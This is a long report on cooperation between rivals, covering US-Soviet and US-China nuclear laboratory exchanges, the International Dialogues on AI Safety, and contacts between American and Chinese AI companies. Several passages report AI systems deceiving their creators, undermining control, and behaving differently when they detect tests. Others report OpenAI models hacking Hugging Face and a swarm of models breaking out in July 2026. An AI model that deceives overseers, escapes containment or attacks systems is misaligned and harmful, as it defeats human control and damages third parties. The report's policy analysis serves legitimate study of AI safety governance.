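Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. These acquaintances soon became useful, when the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. Its weapons institutes were short of money, and American officials worried about the safety of their weapons, materials and experts. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, first visited the two main Russian weapons institutes in 1992. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) dates the American-Russian laboratory programme from that visit.

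The laboratories worked together on basic science, including fusion experiments driven by explosives. Hecker thinks science is the best place to start because it builds the trust that people need for more sensitive subjects. The most urgent of these was the security of nuclear material. A site has to know how much plutonium and uranium it holds, measure the contents of containers (preferably without opening them), and stop people from stealing the material. The laboratories worked on this directly with the Russian institutes, alongside a larger American government programme to secure weapons, materials and facilities across the former Soviet Union.

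According to the Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, the cooperation lasted for over two decades and helped establish modern security and accounting systems, until the conflict in Ukraine put it in doubt. For most of that time, the two sides had unusually good reasons to continue. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists met as equals. Poorly guarded plutonium in Russia was also dangerous to Americans, whatever they thought of the Russian government.

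### Chinese laboratories

Chinese weapons scientists sought out Los Alamos long before a formal programme existed. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with little-known ties to the Chinese weapons programme, visited with a delegation in 1978 and spent the next sixteen years introducing people. In 1990 he arranged for five Americans to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site. Hecker was struck by how much his colleagues were allowed to see, even though the hosts knew three of the visitors had links to intelligence analysis.

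When Hecker planned his own visit in 1994, Yang advised him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing." A scientist could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, but an official would have to go through a military commission in Beijing. In October Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's main site in Mianyang. The Chinese proposed eight subjects for joint work, including lasers, shock waves, computing and the control of nuclear material.

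Washington allowed much less. The State Department had authorised contact in July, but officials from six government bodies then supervised the programme. Many worried about espionage and possible Chinese help for the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The officials restricted the first projects to non-proliferation and safeguards, the measurement and accounting used to detect missing nuclear material. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how locks, sensors and accounting methods could work as one system.

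The visits gave Americans a rare but limited view of the Chinese weapons complex. Hecker learned only later that, during the week his group spent in Mianyang, the academy had exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur to test the principles of a more advanced warhead.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. Two of the companies, Loral and Hughes, later paid fines of $14 million and $32 million. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had some information on seven American warheads, including detailed information on the W-88, the warhead of a submarine missile.

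The committee's classified report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of the designs in its next intercontinental missiles. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors later charged Lee with moving secret data to an insecure computer, but not with giving it to China. Lee spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information and received an apology from the judge. The newspaper later admitted that it had not been sceptical enough of its government sources.

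Two groups of experts examined the report's claims. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, writing for the Director of Central Intelligence, agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88. The panel thought this information had probably helped China concentrate on the most promising lines of work. But it thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads, and it found no sign that the information had yet affected China's deployed missiles. A group of Stanford scholars went further and wrote that the committee had got important facts wrong and drawn unwarranted conclusions. They complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned by spying and how much from published sources.

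The charge of espionage was therefore sound, but the claims about what China had gained from it went beyond the evidence. The case against the laboratory exchanges was weaker still. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first joint workshop, so the safeguards projects cannot have been the source of the leak. The dates do not rule out the visits of the 1970s and 1980s. Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and has an interest in its reputation, though he also calls Lee's security violations egregious.

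The Jeremiah panel had advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might be valuable for safety and non-proliferation. Instead, American agencies and Congress discouraged the contacts, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the American laboratories. The Cox Report had also hurt the Chinese scientists, because many people in China believed it. Even relatives of the men who had built the country's weapons suspected them of copying.

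That injury helps to explain why the exchange never properly resumed. Around 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who headed Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter saying that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wanted to restart the work, but he could persuade the Bush administration to accept only "legal", not "beneficial".

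Chinese civilian institutes did resume work with the Americans. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved the protection of radioactive material at eleven facilities, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Official cooperation has since lapsed again, but in July 2026 American and Chinese experts met at the centre for a private dialogue organised by NTI, an American non-profit, and two Chinese bodies (NTI, 2026).

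The break did not isolate the weapons scientists, who had worked with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. Russian publications that Hecker reviewed describe a great deal of joint science relevant to weapons and very little work on security or safeguards. The exchange that broke down had covered security and safeguards, the subjects Washington cared about most.

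### Telling a rival about a lock

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Donald Brennan sketched such a lock for Soviet delegates at Pugwash in 1962. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the American government also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries were safer if no Soviet officer could start a war alone, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Soviet engineers could use the idea to build locks for their own bombs.

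Chinese scientists asked for the same help in 1982, when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur as a private citizen. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought them very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have got help from Russia.

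### Why some of the work lasted

Government consent mattered in every case, including the one a private group started. NRDC could raise money and hire seismologists, but it needed the Politburo to open Kazakhstan and the State Department to issue visas. The American government's reluctance delayed the Nevada stations more than any technical problem did.

Narrow tasks made consent easier to get, because an official could approve a seismometer or a safeguards workshop without approving closer relations with a rival. But a task can become too narrow to interest the people who matter. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on safeguards and related subjects. Most of the others cared about maintaining weapons without testing them, and the science behind it. By restricting the programme to safeguards, Washington kept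 its secrets safer but lost touch with the weapons scientists whom Los Alamos had spent years getting to know.

Results that outsiders could see also helped. Markey could show the House a seismogram a month after the first station opened. The benefits of guarding plutonium are harder to show, because success means that none is stolen. Brooks had nothing as simple as a seismogram to show when he needed to persuade colleagues that the work with China had been beneficial. Even good measurements did not settle political arguments, as American officials kept alleging Soviet violations for years after the Kazakh stations began recording.

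The Chinese programme was the most exposed to American domestic politics. Republicans in Congress were attacking President Clinton's China policy, and their attacks came to include the laboratories. The programme was also harder to defend than the Russian one because China had more to learn. Hecker argues that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and organised research than in particular weapons secrets. The academy later rebuilt itself on similar lines. None of that required espionage, so an exchange could follow every rule about secrets and still make a rival stronger. Hecker still considers the exchange worthwhile for the security improvements and the view it gave of China's nuclear programme, but a sceptic could accept his facts and disagree.

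### How AI companies differ

A weapons laboratory works for the state, so officials can decide what its scientists may discuss and can order them to continue. An AI company is closer to NRDC. Its managers can start a conversation without waiting for a summit, though they must obey export rules and cannot make promises for their government. They can also stop whenever the conversation no longer suits the business, and they may worry about losing customers to the other lab, which Los Alamos never had to do with Mianyang.

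Safety is also harder to separate from the rest of the work in AI than in nuclear weapons. A better fence around a plutonium store does not make a bomb more powerful, but some AI safety methods also improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A company that teaches such a method to a rival may help it compete.

AI researchers have the advantage of already knowing one another, whereas American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together in 1988, after four decades of building bombs against each other. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it possible to train much deeper neural networks. These ties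 make it easy to find someone to call, but they would also give a future congressional committee many more contacts to investigate than Cox's committee had.

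## What have the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed, and who acted on it?

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have held five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since October 2023 and signed a joint statement each time. In the first, they asked governments for general rules to keep AI under human control. In the latest, from April 2026, they warned that the world had a year to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their requests are fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to show that anyone acted because of them.

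### Organisers and participants

Four scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, organises the meetings. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the forum after helping to set up the first dialogue. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project of the safety research group FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024.

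Each meeting also has partners. The Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed institute, helped host the second, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, helped with the third in Venice. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the fourth. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists such partners but does not identify who paid. This omission matters, as Pugwash's trouble with its first patron showed.

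Four of the 19 people who signed the first statement worked in China. Of the 24 who signed a statement in Beijing five months later, 13 did, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu; and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed the Beijing statement. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the next two statements, but no employee of OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek signed any of the first four.

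The scientists agree on their text before they show it to policymakers or executives. In Venice, they spent the first day discussing warning thresholds, verification and international institutions, and drafted a statement from those discussions. Policymakers and other experts, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined on the second day to hear the proposals and work out how to promote them. In Beijing, the second day's guests were senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). The first day of these meetings is Track 2, and the second is closer to Track 1.5. IDAIS does not say who writes the first draft or which proposals the participants reject.

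### Five statements

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The organisers published its statement on 31 October, the day before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories wanted governments to define "red lines" for AI, but did not specify where the lines should be. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it. The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

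IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, sets out five red lines. An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", and should not take actions that unduly increase its power. It should not give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction. It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm. It should also not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

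The line on self-improvement also covers a system that creates new systems as capable as itself. This is the closest the statements come to describing a breakthrough, but the wording is ambiguous. The Californian company rumoured to have a system that does most of its research could argue that it has respected the line if managers approve every training run and engineers help to carry it out. But the signatories wrote about what a system is able to do. On a strict reading, a model that could do the whole job alone has crossed the line even if people sign off each step. The signatories did not say how much a human has to contribute, though "assistance" suggests more than approval.

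IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the September 2024 meeting in Venice, proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model is approaching a red line. If a model started to give useful but incomplete advice on making a pathogen, for example, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Passing a set of tests would not be enough, because tests that find no danger do not prove that none exists. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model further or released it.

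The Venice signatories also wanted governments to plan together for emergencies and to cooperate on AI safety, keeping it separate from the competition over capabilities. They proposed international safety research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research, instead of again asking companies for a third of their budgets.

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, focused mainly on evidence that AI systems deceive people. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. This was a problem for the Venice plan because a model that detects a test and behaves well during it can stay below every threshold. The scientists asked for monitoring before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

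The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces its statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and said some damage was now likely. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a release, and to write those levels into a legal compact. They also asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and limits on who can use the most dangerous biological capabilities.

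They gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordinating this work. They could agree on so much partly because they were worried about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, whom both governments want to stop, and asked for no limits on either state's own cyber forces.

By this time the scientists' own evidence suggested that AI had reached some of the Beijing red lines or come close. They wrote in London that AI systems could carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks, and that they outperformed experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. But the London statement mentions neither the red lines nor the shutdowns that the signatories had called for at Oxford. Three months later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which looks like it crossed the cyberattack line, if the harm was serious enough. Nobody is responsible for deciding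 when a system has crossed a line, so developers can cross one without having to admit it.

### What developers would have to disclose

Nearly all the disclosures the scientists proposed would go from a developer to its own government. At Oxford they asked for compulsory registration of the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain level of capability, including models a company keeps to itself. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their risk management policies, and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Asking for predictions is shrewd because a company that predicts its model's behaviour badly probably does not understand the model.

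The Beijing signatories added large training runs to the proposed register, so that a government could learn about a model before anyone knew what it could do. The scientists went furthest in Venice, proposing that national authorities receive registrations and incident reports and agree on tripwires, meaning warning signs that call for a set response. The authorities would also draw up a joint contingency plan and meet in a new international body. Independent auditors would have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Governments might eventually be able to check each other's declarations of large training runs, once researchers had worked out how to do so without exposing secrets.

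The London proposals include more immediate sharing between countries, but this sharing concerns misuse. Governments would work with companies to exchange indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, such as the traces an attacker leaves, so that a group caught in one country would find it harder to continue its attacks in another.

These rules would reveal only some breakthroughs, and only to some people. If a model suddenly became much better at cyberattacks, its developer would have to tell its own government. A discovery that reduced the computing needed for training might go unnoticed. If governments required companies to register every training run above 10^26 operations, a company with a method that needed a tenth of the usual computing could match a rival's run of 5 × 10^26 operations with one of 5 × 10^25, which it would not have to register. A threshold based on capability would apply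 to the resulting model, but only after the company had trained and tested it.

The rival laboratory would learn nothing in either case. Washington would hear about a Californian breakthrough, but the managers in Beijing would still have only their rumour. In Venice, the scientists proposed an international body to deal with safety measures, but they did not ask governments to tell it which company was ahead.

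### Who acted on the statements

Ya-Qin Zhang has made the strongest claim for the dialogues' influence. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in making policy. He is well placed to know about policymaking in Beijing, but he helped found the series and did not name a policy. FAR.AI also reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines in March 2024, but this did not commit them to any action.

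It is easier to show that other people repeated the scientists' ideas. At the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, cited the five red lines and asked for an international network of tests to warn when any country was approaching them. The Venice signatories proposed early-warning thresholds four months later, so ideas may have moved in both directions. By September 2025 the phrase "red lines" had clearly spread, mostly among people who were already worried about AI. That month more than 200 prominent people, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked governments to set red lines for AI, according to CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

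The most promising evidence of influence on Chinese companies comes from Shanghai, where the fourth dialogue ended on 25 July 2025. The next day, CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, led the release of new safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the new commitments added international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI to a version from December 2024. Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has signed several IDAIS statements, attended the release. Two CAICT staff members, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, had signed the scientists' statement that week.

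Even so, the drafters of the commitments can hardly have waited for the scientists' statement, which was finished just before the release. They could have taken the ideas from earlier dialogues or from the commitments that companies had made in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the new emphasis as marginal and notes that DeepSeek was absent from this round and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

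The Shanghai AI Laboratory did more, publishing its own risk management framework and results from tests of frontier models that same week. Its researchers had signed the Venice statement, which called for similar work. But a laboratory that already took these risks seriously would have been a natural host for the dialogue, so it might have published the framework without IDAIS.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found broader evidence that foreign ideas about AI safety were spreading in China. It studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new network of institutions that is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Carnegie considered the network a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but was unsure how much influence it would have in China. IDAIS was only one of the ways the foreign ideas could have arrived.

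Similar statements from Chinese leaders are weaker evidence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of preventing a loss of control over AI and called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). His words resemble the Venice statement, but Chinese officials also use the terms "early warning" and "emergency response" for floods and epidemics. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford publication, noted that this was Xi's first known mention of the danger of losing control of AI, but they were not sure he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. An essay published a day earlier in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a wider concern with preserving human judgment and power.

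Xi also has other advisers. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. The phrase "red lines" is even weaker evidence of IDAIS's influence. *Senior officials call for legal 'red lines' in AI development* (Jiang, 2025) reported that Chinese officials called for legal red lines in AI in November 2025, but officials there have long used the phrase for other limits, such as those on the loss of farmland.

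In the main test so far in the United States, the scientists did not get what they had asked for. In London they had called for legal limits on the release of models with dangerous cyber skills, because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Five months later, six American companies signed an accord with the White House made up of voluntary measures, with no formal means of enforcement.

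### How much can the scientists do?

Few IDAIS participants run AI companies, and a researcher like Bowman signs for himself, not for Anthropic. The usual reply is that Pugwash scientists did not command missiles either, but could reach people who did. IDAIS has some of that access in China. During the Shanghai dialogue, on 24 July 2025, Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member, met Hinton and other guests of a large AI conference, TMTPost reported.

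The scientists have had less access to American officials than to Chinese ones. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and IDAIS does not mention a session with senior American officials at any of the first four. Individual participants may have good contacts in Washington. But the difference in access matters because most frontier AI companies are American, so the US government has the most to regulate.

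A different worry is that none of the Chinese participants, some of whom work for state institutes, could easily sign a statement that embarrassed the Communist Party. The statements do avoid the worst quarrels between the two governments. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts don't mention export controls, for example. The Chinese participants could also easily ask for compulsory registration, because China already required companies to register many AI services with the government.

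But the Chinese scientists also signed proposals that would be inconvenient at home. In Beijing they agreed that countries should have to pass an international audit before their companies could sell AI abroad. In London they agreed that delays are especially important for powerful models with open weights, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. So it seems unlikely that these scientists were only repeating official positions. Where they did stay close to the official view, foreigners could still learn something from their signatures about what the Chinese government might accept.

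The statements bind nobody, since scientists cannot make law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from a separate scientific exchange, is not binding either. But a proposal can still be useful if officials pick it up later, as Khrushchev did with the black boxes. Speed is the more serious problem, because Soviet leaders took years to accept limits on missile defence, while the London signatories thought the world had about twelve months.

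### The letter of October 2026

After the summer's accidents, some of the same scientists tried a more public approach. On 13 October 2026, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing such systems and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. They also wanted developers to start by isolating these models from outside networks, under independent supervision, without waiting for governments to create the body.

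A letter like this gets its influence from publicity and the number of people who sign it. Hundreds can sign within days because they only have to accept a finished text. At an IDAIS meeting, about thirty people have to agree on the wording with colleagues from a rival country, and some then have to defend it to officials in person. That produces fewer signatures, but each is better evidence of what the two sides can accept. The letter, however, reaches voters and legislators whom no IDAIS participant will ever meet, including those in the United States.

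Publicity also makes it harder for people to change their minds. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters four days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Having said so publicly, she could not easily endorse a new international body the following week, though she might have discussed the gaps in the Act at a private meeting. But an open letter also shows who did not sign. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not among the signatories, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. IDAIS invites its participants, so its statements show little about how many scientists disagree.

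The proposed registry would give rivals more information than the IDAIS plans would. If it became public, laboratories in Beijing and California could read about each other's containment failures. A company would not have to report a breakthrough that involved no accident.

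## Where do American and Chinese AI companies talk to each other?

Employees of American and Chinese AI companies meet mainly at events that third parties organise, such as government summits, scientific conferences and closed expert meetings. Almost no direct channels between the companies are publicly known. Some contact goes through intermediaries instead, chiefly Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that cited the IDAIS red lines at the Seoul summit.

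### The Geneva meetings

In July and October 2023, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss AI safety. The Financial Times first reported the meetings in January 2024. DailyAI, a news site that summarised the newspaper's report, lists Tsinghua University and other state-backed bodies on the Chinese side. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent. Google DeepMind did not take part either, but it received a briefing.

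It is harder to establish what the meetings achieved. In *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, Asia Business Daily interpreted them as a move towards cooperation on safety measures, but this interpretation expresses hope more than it reports a result.

American developers sent their own employees, but the large Chinese developers did not. An OpenAI employee could learn how researchers at Tsinghua thought about the dangers of AI, and perhaps what they were telling officials, but had nobody to ask how ByteDance tested its models. The Chinese guests could ask such questions of people who worked for the leading American companies. But if the Americans wanted to reach the Chinese government, academics from state-backed institutions may have been more useful than ByteDance engineers, just as Topchiev was useful for reaching the Soviet government at Pugwash.

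### Promises in public

Companies can also communicate with their rivals through public promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Beijing developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

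If every signatory had published its limits as promised, Zhipu could have compared OpenAI's limits with its own without arranging a meeting. But the Chinese signatories had not done so by the time AI Frontiers checked. Even a complete set of published limits would have left out the most sensitive fact, how close each company's best model has come to them.

Chinese organisations have since done more of this work at home. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers a round of corporate safety commitments in early 2025 and the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions announced at that winter's AI summit in France. The Carnegie Endowment traces the association back to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. Their concern became more respectable in 2023 because of Britain's AI summit,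 which senior Chinese figures attended, and an international statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, which some of them signed. The association gives foreign safety institutes a contact in China, but an OpenAI engineer who wants to compare notes with an Alibaba engineer would still have to find one independently.

American safety researchers may find it easier to reach their counterparts at ByteDance. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for alignment and preparedness, which will try to make sure that models follow human intentions and safety limits. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes Seed as the first frontier laboratory in China to have such a department. The department is still small, and AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports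 that Seed wants to recruit ten researchers from around the world. But a safety researcher in California who discovers a dangerous flaw that probably affects everyone's models now has an obvious person to write to in at least one Chinese company.

### Talks at think tanks

The longest-running private dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua, concerns AI in national security, so it affects companies only indirectly. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons among the worries the two countries share. The big developers also test their models for these dangers, and engineers would find it easier to discuss the tests if policy experts agreed on what to fear.

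In early October 2026, three American experts discussed at Brookings what the two governments might start with. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings in favour of "selective sharing," in which each side would begin with limited information about a few worrying incidents, some of it already public. For example, Chinese and American engineers could go through the published reports on the July attack on Hugging Face together and find out whether they drew the same lessons, without revealing anything. This would be safe because they would learn little about each other's systems.

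Matt Sheehan, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, wanted technical exchanges on two problems that companies have not solved: how to judge whether people could lose control of a system, and how to test a system that behaves differently once it recognises the test. He also asked how to build a secure sandbox, a closed environment that a model cannot escape while it runs. Events that July had made this a practical question. Sheehan thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to restraint.

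James Andrew Lewis, who once negotiated with China, thought it was too early for arms control on AI because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data. This objection is stronger against a treaty than against talks between companies, which can compare sandboxes while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is and might produce some of the missing data.

### The Singapore exchange

More companies came to Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 for the government's second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. More than a hundred people from 13 countries took part. Contributors to the resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. All of them contributed as individuals, not on behalf of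 their employers.

Officials also took part, so the exchange was closer to a Track 1.5 dialogue than to a meeting of companies. Britain, South Korea, Japan and the European Union each had someone from an AI safety body or regulator. China had two researchers from CAICT, the institute under its industry ministry. The participant list includes nobody from an American government agency, so the US government would have had to hear about the discussions from the private participants.

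Three lead writers, from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, drafted the text by updating the consensus that the first exchange produced in 2025. They took research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by 29 governments, and from other lists of priorities. They sent the draft to a steering committee of fourteen and to all the participants, and revised it several times in response to written and in-person comments. They aimed to keep what a wide range of researchers could broadly agree on.

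This is a looser kind of agreement than a signed IDAIS statement. An Alibaba employee is listed as a contributor, which shows that he was involved but not that he approved every paragraph, let alone that Alibaba did. The writers started from published proposals and showed their drafts to competitors and officials from several countries, so no company would reveal a secret, such as a breakthrough, in such a document. A Huawei engineer might have learned more from an OpenAI engineer in an informal conversation, but neither would be likely to publish it.

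The consensus argues that an accident or misuse anywhere can do harm everywhere, and that a few notorious incidents could turn the public against AI as a whole. It concludes that every company and country has an interest in sharing some safety information, even with rivals, as long as that excludes sensitive intellectual property. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards.

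The comparison with aviation makes the problem look easier than it is. Plane crashes are public, and investigators with legal powers determine the cause, but when a model escapes from a laboratory's sandbox, the company may be the only one to know and can decide whether to tell anybody. Aircraft makers also rarely have to consider whether their government regards another manufacturer as a threat to national security.

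The writers' first example of information worth sharing is a risk threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has to act. Suppose OpenAI told Huawei that it would hold back any model that could take over a company network without help. Huawei would learn what OpenAI was afraid of, but nothing about how to build such a model. Sharing thresholds can still give something away, because a company that suddenly adds one for a new ability may be hinting at what its next model can do. The writers also recommend shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents.

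Two of the research priorities bear more directly on the problem of a hidden breakthrough. The consensus calls for ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research, and for secure systems that would alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold. These would catch the system that the managers in Beijing heard about from their former colleague. It also calls for hardware mechanisms that would let a company, or even a state, prove it was keeping a commitment without exposing its secrets. But the alerts, like the disclosures that IDAIS proposed, would go to authorities, and somebody still has to make both ideas work.

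The exchange's most practical result is a companion report on AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. It came out in July 2026, the month the swarm of OpenAI models broke out. The report draws on information from leading developers about how they manage agents, academic research, and the rules of the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. It sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. According to the report, some of the principles are well established, but controlling many agents working together is an open problem.

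### Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes as a social enterprise for AI safety and governance. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on how China approaches AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the Politico report that revealed the visit a month later. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington and took part in an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

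Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

Many people at American companies had already been thinking about a slowdown. In July *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories wanted Washington to help pace the AI race. More than 1,300 signed an open letter about the acceleration of AI, and OpenAI later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In September Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China and called communication a "starting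 place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China*).

A company that might slow down needs to know how likely its rivals are to do the same. Let q be the probability that they would, G what the company gains if everyone slows down together, and D what it loses by slowing down alone. Slowing down makes sense if qG > (1 − q)D, or

q > D/(G + D).

If an American company would lose three times as much by slowing down alone as it would gain by slowing down together with Chinese companies, it needs to be more than 75% sure that they would slow down too. A smaller lead increases the loss from slowing down alone, because the company will be overtaken sooner. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures quoted by China Daily, the best Chinese models were about 15% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% in May and only 3% after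 a DeepSeek release in September. So American companies had more reason to ask about China in October than in January, and needed a more reliable answer.

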